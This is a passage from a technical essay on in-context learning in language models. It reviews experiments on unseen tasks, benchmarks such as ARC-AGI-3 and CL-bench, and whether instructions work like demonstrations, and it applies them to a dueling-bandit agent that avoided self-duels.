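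They measured the distance in small networks trained on three arithmetic tasks, where they could calculate the ideal answer exactly. For instructions close to a familiar one, the largest gap between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones was about 0.13 after one demonstration and 0.10 after 64. For instructions four times as far from the familiar ones as those typically are from each other, the gap was 0.53 after one demonstration and 0.56 after 64, so more demonstrations did not reduce it. A gap of 0.56 can make a wrong answer probable when the right one should be nearly certain.

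They also tested a large model, Qwen3-235B, on one three-digit addition with the answer 1345. The prompt contained up to 50 solved examples, all with sums as the answers but the wrong sign in place of the plus. In one version, the sign was always multiplication. In another, it was chosen at random for each example from multiplication, division and minus. The researchers measured how much each additional example changed the probability of the correct digits. When the sign stayed the same, the changes were large at first and then became smaller. When the sign varied, there were still large jumps late in the sequence.

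This matches the difference between a fixed penalty and a growing one. The test is modest, though, because it follows a single sum and measures how stable the model's probabilities are, not how often the model is right. The signs also can't be called truly unsupported, because no one can tell whether their probability in pretraining was exactly zero.

If the word "duel" misled the agents, it introduced a single fixed bias, since its meaning stayed the same throughout the prompt. The theory then predicts that a moderate number of demonstrations would overcome it. A worked round in which someone picks Arm 5 twice and earns the full reward would be strong evidence that an arm can duel itself, because such a round would otherwise be very unlikely. The agents' prompt contained no such round.

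### Limits of the account

Researchers disagree on whether language models are Bayesian reasoners. Jerry Wei and colleagues cite work on small networks that appear to learn from demonstrations by fitting a rule to them, using standard methods such as ridge regression and gradient descent, instead of choosing among known tasks. Correct demonstrations should on average make the right answer more probable to a Bayesian reasoner, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 fell from 95.0% to 23.3% at counting circles after 16 correct examples. The 27-billion-weight version stayed at about 95%. Wang and colleagues suspect that similar declines on the animal and traffic-sign questions were caused by the length of the prompt, which can exceed 100,000 tokens with so many images.

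The sum of log odds is therefore an approximation, and it works better for large models than for small ones. It predicts well which prompts will help more than others, but it can't give the number of demonstrations a real model needs, because no one has measured the prior odds or the value of an instruction in nats for a task such as the self-duel.

Demonstrations also can't lead an ideal Bayesian reasoner to a task to which its prior gives zero probability, no matter how many it sees. Premise 3 is about whether real models have this limit. The answer doesn't affect the self-duel if, as seems likely, the agents knew the task and lacked only one use of a word.

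An agent faces a further difficulty because it produces most of its own evidence. A model that reads a prepared prompt gets whatever demonstrations the author chose, but the dueling bandit agent got a record of duels it had picked itself. While it avoided self-duels, it could not learn from that record that they were allowed. An occasional self-duel would not have helped much either, because the summary had no line for self-duels. When GPT-4 Turbo did choose Arm 5 for both sides of a duel, the next prompt did not mention it. The feedback also showed only which side had won. The agent never saw the reward, which was the only information that would have shown that the self-duel was the better choice.

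The agent therefore gained evidence about the arms in every round, but got none about the rule beyond what the system prompt had supplied in round 1. Such an agent should find the best arm quickly, then keep avoiding the self-duel at a roughly constant rate. GPT-4 Turbo's steadily rising strong regret fits this, but excessive exploration would produce a similar pattern. Adding a few recorded self-duels and their rewards to the history would test the explanation. If the agent then settled on Arm 5, that would show it had lacked evidence about the rule that the prompt could have supplied.

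## Whether in-context learning can acquire an unseen task

According to premise 3, in-context learning can't generalise to tasks that are out of distribution. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has this limit if the task had zero probability in training, but a trained network need not follow Bayes' rule. Outsiders can't list the tasks in a commercial model's training data, so researchers study the question with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Because they generate the training tasks themselves, they know exactly which tasks were not in the model's training data.

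### Functions instead of text

In most of these experiments, a task is a mathematical function. The model reads demonstrations, which are inputs paired with their outputs (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on), then predicts the output for a new input. The function changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations.

A task can be "unseen" in three senses. It may be a new function from a family the model trained on, such as y = 3x for a model trained on other straight lines. It may come from a part of the family left out of training, such as lines with a negative slope. Or the whole family may be new, such as y = x² for a model trained only on straight lines. Studies that seem to contradict one another often use "unseen" in different senses.

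Xia and colleagues base premise 3 on *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), which mainly tests models on families of functions that were not in their training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The first was trained only on linear functions of 20 numbers, the second only on quadratic functions, which square each number before taking a weighted sum, and the third only on functions computed by small two-layer neural networks. They then tested each model on all three families.

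Each model reached an error near zero on new functions from the family it was trained on. To interpret the results on other families, Wang and colleagues fitted a function from the model's training family to the same examples by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error approached that of the fitted function. For instance, a model trained on linear functions treated quadratic data as if it were linear.

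A learner that can only fit straight lines through the origin can make large errors when the data follow a curve. The points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4) all lie on y = x², but the best such line is flat, so the learner would predict 0 for x = 3, where the right answer is 9. More examples wouldn't help if they were spread evenly on both sides of zero.

The error curves show that, on new families, the models trained on linear and quadratic functions did especially badly after exactly 20 examples. A linear function of 20 numbers has 20 coefficients, so 20 examples are just enough to determine them, and fitting such a function to nonlinear data can then produce wildly wrong coefficients. The high error at that number suggests that the models were still fitting linear functions instead of adapting to the new family.

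### Combinations and extremes

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of families of functions. In one mixture of linear functions, half depended on all 20 inputs and half on only two. After 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients, the model predicted about as well on each kind as a specialist trained on that kind alone, so having to infer the family from the examples barely reduced its accuracy. The specialists did poorly on each other's functions, even though both kinds are linear.

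Another model, trained on straight lines and waves, could continue either from a few points, but it failed when Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it the sum of a line and a wave. If one dominated, the model approximated the sum with that one. If both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. The model had not learned to combine the two, whereas a person who knows lines and waves would probably recognise a wave that climbs along a slope.

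The researchers also tested waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones. A task can therefore appear in the training data and still be too rare to learn, as in the experiment where Huang and colleagues inserted invented tasks into pretraining text.

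It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to language. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat the test with tokens instead of continuous numbers, the model barely learned.

### How a model chooses among trained tasks

Wang and colleagues also trained one model on all three of their families and tested it on four new kinds of function, including cubes and sums of linear and quadratic terms. On each, its error was about the same as that of the best single-family model. They call this the "low-test-error preference", meaning that a model tends to use the family from its training that fits the examples in the prompt with the least error.

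To explain it, they use a formula that Lin and Lee derived in 2024 for an ideal learner. Suppose the training tasks are linear and form clusters. Cluster m makes up a share πₘ of the training data, its inputs are scattered around a typical input μₘ, and its coefficients around typical values wₘ. After T examples, the learner gives each cluster a new weight π̃. For two clusters α and β,

π̃(α) / π̃(β) = [π(α) / π(β)] × exp(Ψμ + Ψw)

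The term Ψμ measures how much closer the inputs in the prompt are to those of α than to those of β. The term Ψw measures how much better α's coefficients explain the outputs. Written out, the first is

Ψμ = [Σ‖μ(β) − xᵢ‖² − Σ‖μ(α) − xᵢ‖²] / [2(σx² + (T + 1)σμ²)]

where the sums run over the T examples and the new input. The variance σx² describes how much inputs vary within a prompt, and σμ² how much their average varies between prompts from the same cluster.

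The top and the bottom of this fraction both grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, so Ψμ levels off. The table shows this for invented values, with σx² = 1, σμ² = 0.1 and a squared distance to α that is smaller by 1 on average:

| Inputs in the prompt | Ψμ | Factor in favour of α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 141 |
| No limit | 5 | 148 |

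If β started out 1,000 times as common as α, the inputs alone could never reverse the odds. All the inputs in a prompt share one average, and adding more only gives a more precise estimate of it. Similarly, measuring someone's height to the nearest micrometre won't show which of two countries they come from, because people of that height live in both.

Wang and colleagues give no limit for Ψw, but it probably levels off for the same reason, since all the examples in a prompt share one set of coefficients. In the earlier log-odds account, evidence could build up indefinitely because the comparison was between two fixed tasks, whereas here it is between broad families that overlap.

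The theorem states that Ψw is not negative if α's errors on the examples are no larger than β's. Even if correct, this only means that the outputs don't count against the better-fitting cluster, not that the cluster wins. The proof assumes that for every example x, the smallest eigenvalue of xxᵀ is at least 1, but that eigenvalue is always zero when the input has more than one dimension. As written, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to the paper's own tests, which use 3 or 20 dimensions.

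The evidence for the preference comes from experiments. In a calculation with four clusters and three-dimensional inputs, the clusters with smaller errors received larger weights. A test in ordinary language also supports it. Wang and colleagues labelled sentences with three meaningless strings, each of which could stand for a sentiment, a subject or a continent. "RqF" meant positive, science or Asia, depending on the prompt, and "SdK" meant negative, arts or Africa. A sentence about a breathtaking exhibition in Dubai labelled "SdK" fits only the classification by subject. As the number of examples grew, the language model increasingly used the right classification.

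Given enough examples, even this idealised learner can learn a linear function with coefficients it hasn't seen, because it also adjusts each cluster's coefficients to fit the examples. However, it can never learn a quadratic function.

### Meaningless labels and a random rule

In tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues, models had to learn to label reviews "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that a model does this by combining two familiar skills rather than learning a new task: it judges the review as usual, then copies the label from a similar example.

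They tested the argument on a numerical task. The model had to classify inputs by a weighted sum, which stood in for judging the review, and then give the arbitrary label that the prompt used for that class. The labels came from a numbered list, and a random shift, different in each sequence, determined which part of the list the sequence used. Prompts were long enough that the right label almost always appeared in them.

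The researchers trained three models on shifts of 100–200, 100–1,000 and 100–2,000. Only the model with the widest training range did well on unseen shifts of 3,000–3,100. Training on many different labels had apparently taught it to look labels up instead of memorizing them. But the wider range of labels made no difference when the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a quadratic rule, so the model could handle new names for its classes but not a new way of sorting inputs into them.

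Wang and colleagues tested a real pretrained language model, Llama-3-8B, on a random rule for assigning words to ten labels. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% that guessing would give. The model did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs throughout, so that it only had to look up the answer. The older Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

The rule's difficulty makes the failure less surprising. Llama represents each word internally as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the rule multiplies the first 30 of these by a random table with 300 entries. A person who saw the words and labels would find no pattern either. Wang and colleagues show that a GPT-2 trained on this type of task can do it, and conclude that unfamiliarity is the main problem. But their GPT-2 had an easier task, with lists of only 20 numbers, so the result doesn't rule out difficulty as part of the cause.

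In another test, Llama-3-8B saw demonstrations in which the answer, such as a translation or an antonym, was spelled backwards. The model tended to reverse the word in the question instead of finding the answer and reversing that. Wang and colleagues suggest that plain reversal is the more common task in text. Plain reversal also takes one less step, and the test scored the model's immediate answer without first asking for the intermediate word.

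### When training covers enough variety

However, transformers can learn some tasks that had zero probability in training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) trained models on noisy linear functions of eight numbers and varied how many functions the training included.

A learner that applied Bayes' rule to this training set would consider only the functions in it. It would predict a weighted average of their outputs, with function i's weight proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²), where Eᵢ is the function's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A function with a total squared error of 1 would count about 55 times as much as one with an error of 3.

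With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like this learner and did badly on new functions. With more training functions, they moved towards ridge regression, a standard method that can fit any linear function. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions by varying the amount of training on each one. Below the threshold, more training made the model fit the functions it had seen more closely. Above it, more training on the same functions made the model better at new ones, although considering only the training functions would have given a lower training loss.

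The threshold depends on the set-up. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions for a smaller transformer. For a larger one, it rose from roughly 16,000 to 65,000 as the number of inputs went from 8 to 32, which is modest because the range of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

"Unseen" here means new coefficients drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training functions. Wang and colleagues object that such functions are only mildly new. They trained models on up to a million linear functions and found no improvement on quadratic functions or small neural networks. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, although they write that it is a refutation. A model can learn to fit every linear function from a limited sample and still be unable to represent a curve.

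Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, went further by leaving out a whole region of one family. Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients, scaled so that every task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained models only on points within a certain angle of a fixed pole, where 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. They then tested the models on points from the whole sphere.

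Models trained on a cap of less than about 120° did well only inside it, while those trained on larger caps did about equally well inside and outside. When the outputs were noisy, or were yes-or-no answers instead of numbers, the change came at about 135°.

These angles sound more modest than they are, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The shares below follow from the geometry:

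| Angle from the pole | Share of sphere, 3 dimensions | Share of sphere, 10 dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% | Some success far outside the cap |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | Accurate mainly inside the cap |
| 120° | 75% | 94% | Accurate everywhere, without noise |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% | Accurate everywhere, with noise |

In ten dimensions, full generalisation thus required training on about 94% of the possible tasks. The threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where that angle covers only 75% of them, so the spread of the training tasks seems to matter more than the percentage covered. The result at 45° is in some ways more impressive, because the models trained on less than 1% of the tasks and already did better on the far side than the best Bayesian learner confined to the cap.

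The tasks on the far side are also less unfamiliar than their position suggests. The opposite of y = 3x is y = −3x, so a task directly opposite a trained one just reverses the sign of every output. Goddard and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw failures on other kinds of new tasks, including functions at right angles to all the trained ones and the new families of functions tested by Yadlowsky and colleagues. They conclude that success may depend on the type of change as well as the variety of the training tasks.

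Two papers suggest that a transformer can sometimes learn a task in context even if the task had zero probability in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training on varied tasks can make the error negligible on a particular set of coefficients with zero density in training. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), a transformer received sample points from a smile-shaped curve that was absent from its training and generated new points along the curve.

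More varied training tasks can raise or lower a simplified transformer's error on linear functions, depending on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found this by deriving an exact formula for the error in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement about transformers if "out of distribution" means zero probability in training. The failures occur mostly on new families of functions, where no adjustment of a known function would give the right answer. For language, no one knows how to draw the boundary between families or how to count the tasks in a body of text.

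### Unfamiliar games

Current language models are thousands of times larger than these transformers and have trained on far more varied material. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether they can learn unfamiliar tasks from experience. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. As in the dueling bandit experiment, the agent can learn only through its context.

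The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at the launch in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without prior knowledge, while every leading language model scored below 1%. The score measures how efficiently a model plays, not the share of games it solves. For each level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared, with a maximum score of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level, so a model with a low score may have learned slowly rather than not at all.

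Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness is the agent scaffolding used for like-for-like comparisons, and it lets a model carry forward notes it selects.

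Some of the early failures came from missing context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. With software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, OpenAI reported 38.3% for the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not cover the same games. Even so, the weights didn't change, and a model can't build on a rule it has worked out if the harness deletes the rule before the next move.

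These results are evidence that large models can learn an unfamiliar task in context, but outsiders can't verify how unfamiliar the games are. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark and its format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder found no proof that it did, but cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on the benchmark. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8.

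That pattern resembles the results from the small transformers that could fit lines and waves but not their sum. Still, a new game made of familiar parts is more like a new member of a known family than a new family. The rise in scores could come from better learning during play, from training that made such games familiar, or from both.

### What this lends to the dueling bandit argument

Wang and colleagues are more cautious about their findings than Xia and colleagues, who cite them. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether models such as GPT-4 share the difficulty, because those models have trained on so many tasks. They deny that in-context learning generalises to a new kind of relation between inputs and outputs, but not that it can handle new instances of a task. The dueling bandit agents were mainly GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview, which are far larger than any model Wang and colleagues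 tested and had been through post-training.

The self-duel also poses a different problem from a quadratic task given to a transformer that has only learned linear functions. The transformer can't produce the right answer except by accident, whereas the dueling bandit agents could already produce a self-duel, and sometimes did, but failed to choose it consistently.

The work on choosing among trained tasks is therefore more relevant than the work on new functions. A preference for low error can correct a wrong assumption only if the assumption leads to errors on the examples. The record of past duels gave the agents no such errors, so the more common reading would keep a higher weight in the reweighting formula. But this would also happen to an ideal learner on a familiar task, so it can happen even if the agents are able to learn new tasks.

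The experiments also differ in whether the models could reason before answering. The small transformers gave each prediction directly, and Llama-3-8B had no intermediate steps in which to find a word before reversing it. Both main dueling bandit agents could write out the payoffs and compare them, which breaks an unfamiliar choice into familiar steps.

The biggest gap is in how the model receives the rule. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model had to infer every function and label mapping from demonstrations. A language model can also read a rule such as "square each input first", which a transformer trained only on numbers can't do. The dueling bandit agents, for example, had been told in words that the best arm should duel itself.

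## Whether an instruction works like a set of examples

Premise 4 is that an instruction, like demonstrations, works by in-context learning. This premise connects the research on demonstrations to the dueling bandit agents. Whether it is true depends partly on what "in-context learning" means.

### Two views

Under the wide definition of Lampinen and colleagues, which includes instructions, in-context learning can arise from any kind of sequence for which

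expected loss with the whole context < expected loss with only the current item and its position

where both sides assume the best possible predictor. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake, since a lower loss means a better prediction.) Even base models follow instructions to some extent, and a description of a task sometimes works almost as well as demonstrations.

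This definition groups instructions and demonstrations by their effect, so it leaves open whether the network processes them in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms for different kinds of in-context learning may interfere with one another.

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that language models solve tasks by "context-directed extrapolation", in which the prompt directs the model to relevant priors from its training and the model extrapolates from them. A base model needs demonstrations for this. Their example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which the base version of Llama 3 70B completes with 12. The model has to infer from the prompt that the answers are one too high, but it can already add. Instruction tuning, which is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, lets an instruction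 replace the demonstrations.

The opposing view is that an instruction can combine known concepts into a rule that no example has shown. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *CL-bench*, where they distinguish in-context learning, which they associate with simple task patterns, from "context learning". In the latter, the prompt supplies new knowledge and the model supplies only the reasoning needed to use it. If a model can learn this way, a limit on what it learns from demonstrations need not apply when it reads a rule.

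Bonial and colleagues cite an experiment that fits both views. After reading the invented phrase "winking at pringles" and its meaning (to indulge in frivolity), models could interpret new sentences that used it. The phrase was new, but every part of its definition was familiar, so the disagreement is mainly about how far a model can combine familiar parts.

The sentence "an option may be compared with itself" uses only common words. To build the rule from them, a model only has to let a equal b in an ordinary comparison between a and b. But if the model uses the words to look up a familiar kind of task, it may find the usual comparison between two different things, which the sentence was meant to rule out.

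The sentence covers every option at once, whereas a record of someone picking Arm 5 twice doesn't show whether the other arms may duel themselves. But the record doesn't depend on how the model interprets "compare" or "duel".

The argument is valid only if "in-context learning" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. The wide definition makes premise 4 true almost automatically, but it weakens the support for premise 3, because the failures with quadratic functions and random word labels came from demonstrations alone. If the term means only learning from demonstrations, those failures are relevant to premise 3, but premise 4 needs separate evidence that instructions work the same way as demonstrations.

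### Shared limits before and after instruction tuning

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared base models given demonstrations with instruction-tuned models given only an instruction, to look for a limit common to both. They trained 90 instruction-tuned models from three open base models, Mistral 7B and the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The standard version used 20,000 training examples from 37 ordinary language tasks.

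They tuned a second version of the model to write worked examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. If the examples helped the base model, the tuned model could turn the instruction into useful examples.

The table shows Llama 2 13B's accuracy on five tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection that the researchers left out of the instruction tuning:

| Task | Guessing | Base model | Base model with demonstrations | Instruction-tuned model |
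|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 33% | 36.9% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Logical deduction | 20% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| Strange stories | 50% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Causal judgement | 50% | 46.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% |

The last two columns are similar, and the tasks that were too hard for one model were also too hard for the other. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't give a model fundamentally new abilities. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that instruction tuning doesn't improve knowledge or skills.

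The similarity disappears on some tasks that were part of the tuning. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the instruction-tuned model scored 80.7%, while the base model with demonstrations scored 37.0%, slightly better than guessing.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant rank correlation, meaning that the two kinds of model tend to do well on the same tasks. The correlation is about 0.68 (1 would be an identical ranking) when calculated from their average scores for Llama 2 13B on all 21 tasks. But the same calculation gives 0.46 for the base model without demonstrations, which mostly did no better than guessing. Part of the correlation must therefore come from differences between the tasks, such as how many answers are possible and how they are scored.

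For tasks like SNLI alone, the reported correlation was 0.78 between the two instruction-tuned versions and 0.71 between the standard version and the base model with generated examples. The correlation between the second version and the base model that used its examples was only 0.36 and not statistically significant.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show that instructions and demonstrations work by the same mechanism. Two students can fail the same exam questions even if one studied the textbook and the other studied solved problems. These were also established language tests, none of which measured whether an instruction could override a contrary tendency learned in pretraining.

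When the researchers translated the prompt for the social situations task into Scottish Gaelic, accuracy fell to 33.6% for the instruction-tuned model and 34.4% for the base model with demonstrations, both close to guessing. Unfamiliar wording hurt performance as much with demonstrations as without them, at least in a model from 2023.

### A one-sentence rule

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned open models on a very simple instruction, to answer multiple-choice questions with only the option's label. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options.

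| Labels | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Valid labels on MMLU-Pro | Valid labels with three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.1% | 35.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Letters | 42.2% | 22.3% | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 20.2% | 44.1% | 56.1% |

Only the labels changed, so the models must have known many answers that they didn't give in the required form. The smaller Phi-3 model, for example, scored 64.4% on MMLU with numbers but 0.03% with letters. Guessing would give 25%, so nearly all its answers must have been in the wrong format.

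The instruction did have some effect. When Lim and Lim removed it, accuracy on MMLU fell by another 10.8 percentage points with Roman numerals, but by only 1.9 points with numbers.

Some of the errors came from a competing habit: many models answered with a number when told to use a letter or Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, the number of models that gave an acceptable label over 80% of the time rose from 7 to 13.

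It is unclear where this tendency came from, especially since multiple-choice questions usually label their options with letters. Lim and Lim attribute it to pretraining in one place and to instruction tuning in another. Their comparison of five of the models with their base versions doesn't settle the question, because instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but reduced the gap between label types in only five.

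Three demonstrations produced no statistically significant improvement on average, but the results for individual models changed a lot. With Roman numerals, the share of valid labels rose from 9% to 66% in Llama 8B, from 11% to 83% in one version of Llama 70B, and from 17% to 90% in another. It fell from 99% to 82% in Qwen 7B.

The gains make sense if the demonstrations and the instruction are both evidence for the same rule. The drop in Qwen 7B is harder to explain this way, because correct examples of a format a model already follows shouldn't make it less likely to follow that format. The drop is more consistent with the interference that Lampinen and colleagues thought possible.

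These results may not apply to the best current models. Lim and Lim tested only open models, stored the models' weights at reduced precision, and tested the largest on just 5% of the questions.

### Long instructions and rulebooks

A model can seem to resist a rule when its instructions are long or incomplete, as an earlier experiment shows. In *When Does In-Context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and five other models on 18 tasks with rules that take people hours to learn. In one task, models had to find and classify the events in a text. The prompt summarised the 77-page guide for human annotators in about 200 tokens and added eight demonstrations. GPT-4 scored 33.7 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for the best specialised system.

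Peng and colleagues examined 50 errors from each of seven tasks. They attributed about 56% of the errors to GPT-4 overlooking details in the text and 29% to it interpreting the categories differently from the guide. They also edited 50 texts that GPT-4 had classified correctly so that the correct answer changed, and GPT-4 repeated its old answer for 27 of them.

The repeated answers could come from a strong prior, but the misunderstood categories are weaker evidence of one because the prompt left out most of the definitions. When the researchers added fuller descriptions in five tasks, four scores fell by 1.4 points or less, and the score for classifying events rose from 31.2 to 36.9. They concluded that the descriptions made performance worse, but with 100 texts per task, the small drops could be due to chance.

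Language models can learn these tasks, since a 20-billion-weight model did much better after fine-tuning on each one. But the prompts combined instructions with demonstrations, so the experiment can't show which of the two was inadequate.

CL-bench tests more directly whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules from a text. Dou and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts, including the laws of a fictional country, rules for new games and manuals for unfamiliar products. The experts made up some of the material, altered some real facts and definitions, and took the rest from specialised or very recent sources. The 1,899 tasks depend on these contexts, which average about 10,000 tokens. Without the context, the model that Dou and colleagues tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

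In the February 2026 results, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%. Newer models may do better, but the gap between GPT-5.1's score and less than 1% shows that a model can use rules and facts it did not learn in pretraining.

The strict scoring also makes the models look worse than they otherwise might. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model must meet all of them to solve a task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

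*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the sources of 17,502 pieces of information needed for its tasks and found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and only 2.0% from implicit examples. Just 0.4% could not be derived from the task or its context, so missing information probably explains few of the failures. The paper also tested twelve methods for improving performance, but they did little better than giving the model the full context.

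Dou and colleagues sorted the errors into overlapping types. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something in it, and 35.3% broke a formatting rule. Better models tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones.

One task asked for a program to deliver hazardous material by drone. The user demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks, but the manual had no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, then wrote an alternative that left out the manual's mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number and destination. A model that loses track of details in a long text would be expected to make these omissions even without a contrary prior.

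CL-bench also includes tasks where the model has to work out a law from data or act in a simulated environment. The ten models solved about 12% of these, compared with 17% of the tasks with stated rule systems. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder than applying them. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data and only 23.7% of those with stated rules. Tasks based on observational data and simulations were the main reason for the low average. The tasks also differed in content and length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stating a rule instead of giving examples.

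### Telling the causes apart

A model can break a stated rule because of a contrary prior, but also because the prompt is too long, a word is unclear or another sentence conflicts with the rule. Changing one thing at a time can separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Change to the prompt | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary prior | Use a similar rule that agrees with the model's habit | Most errors disappear |
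| Length | Add unrelated text | Errors increase even with familiar rules |
| Ambiguity | Define the unclear word | Answers become more accurate and consistent |
| Conflict | Remove the competing sentence | The model follows the remaining rule |

The multiple-choice labels come closest to isolating a prior, because the questions and the length of the instruction stay almost the same. In CL-bench, one could compare contexts that alter real facts with contexts about invented subjects, matched for length and difficulty. Both contain new information, but only the first kind contradicts something the model has probably learned.

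Dou and colleagues found that performance on CL-bench declined with longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was over 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Peng and colleagues saw a similar decline when GPT-4 had to identify relations between people, places and other things in a document. Its score fell from 35 to 5 as the text grew from 20 to 200 words. But a longer document can also contain more relations, so the task may have become harder.

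Lim and Lim created a different kind of conflict in another test by deleting the text of the answer options, leaving only the labels, and still telling the models to pick the correct one. On MMLU, models chose the right label 23.3% of the time when the labels were numbers, close to the rate expected from guessing, but only 13.9% when they were letters. A model that sensibly replied that the options were missing would have failed this test.

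The dueling bandit prompt was short, so its length probably doesn't explain why the model avoided self-duels. The other three causes remain possible, because the prompt used an ambiguous word, told the model to choose arms to duel "each other", and may have contradicted a prior.

### A fair comparison

To test premise 4 properly, researchers would give a model the same rule once in words and once through examples. They could use the sums from Bonial and colleagues. One prompt would contain the instruction "add the two numbers, then add 1", and the other would show several sums solved that way. With either prompt, a model that followed the rule would answer 12 to 8 + 3, and one that fell back on its prior would answer 11.

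The model, questions, answer format and opportunity to reason should stay the same, and neutral text could make the prompts equally long. The examples must also identify the rule as clearly as the sentence does. For instance, "10 + 2 = 13" and "20 + 2 = 23" could fit either "add the two numbers, then add 1" or "add 3 to the first number". To check for such ambiguities, the researchers could show people only the examples and ask them to state the rule.

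In a fair comparison between an instruction and a set of examples, the examples should include worked steps only if the instruction explains them too. Otherwise, the examples might teach the model how to calculate the answer as well as which rule applies. Wu and colleagues included such steps in their base-9 demonstrations and added the demonstrations to an instruction. Lim and Lim also kept the instruction when they added demonstrations, so neither experiment compares an instruction alone with examples alone.

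Each version also needs a control with ordinary addition, so that the difference in accuracy between the ordinary and altered sums shows how much the prior interferes. If this difference were similar for sentences and examples across many rules and models, it would support applying the limits of demonstrations to instructions. If models could follow a sentence but not examples of the same rule, we could infer little about the dueling bandit agents from those limits.

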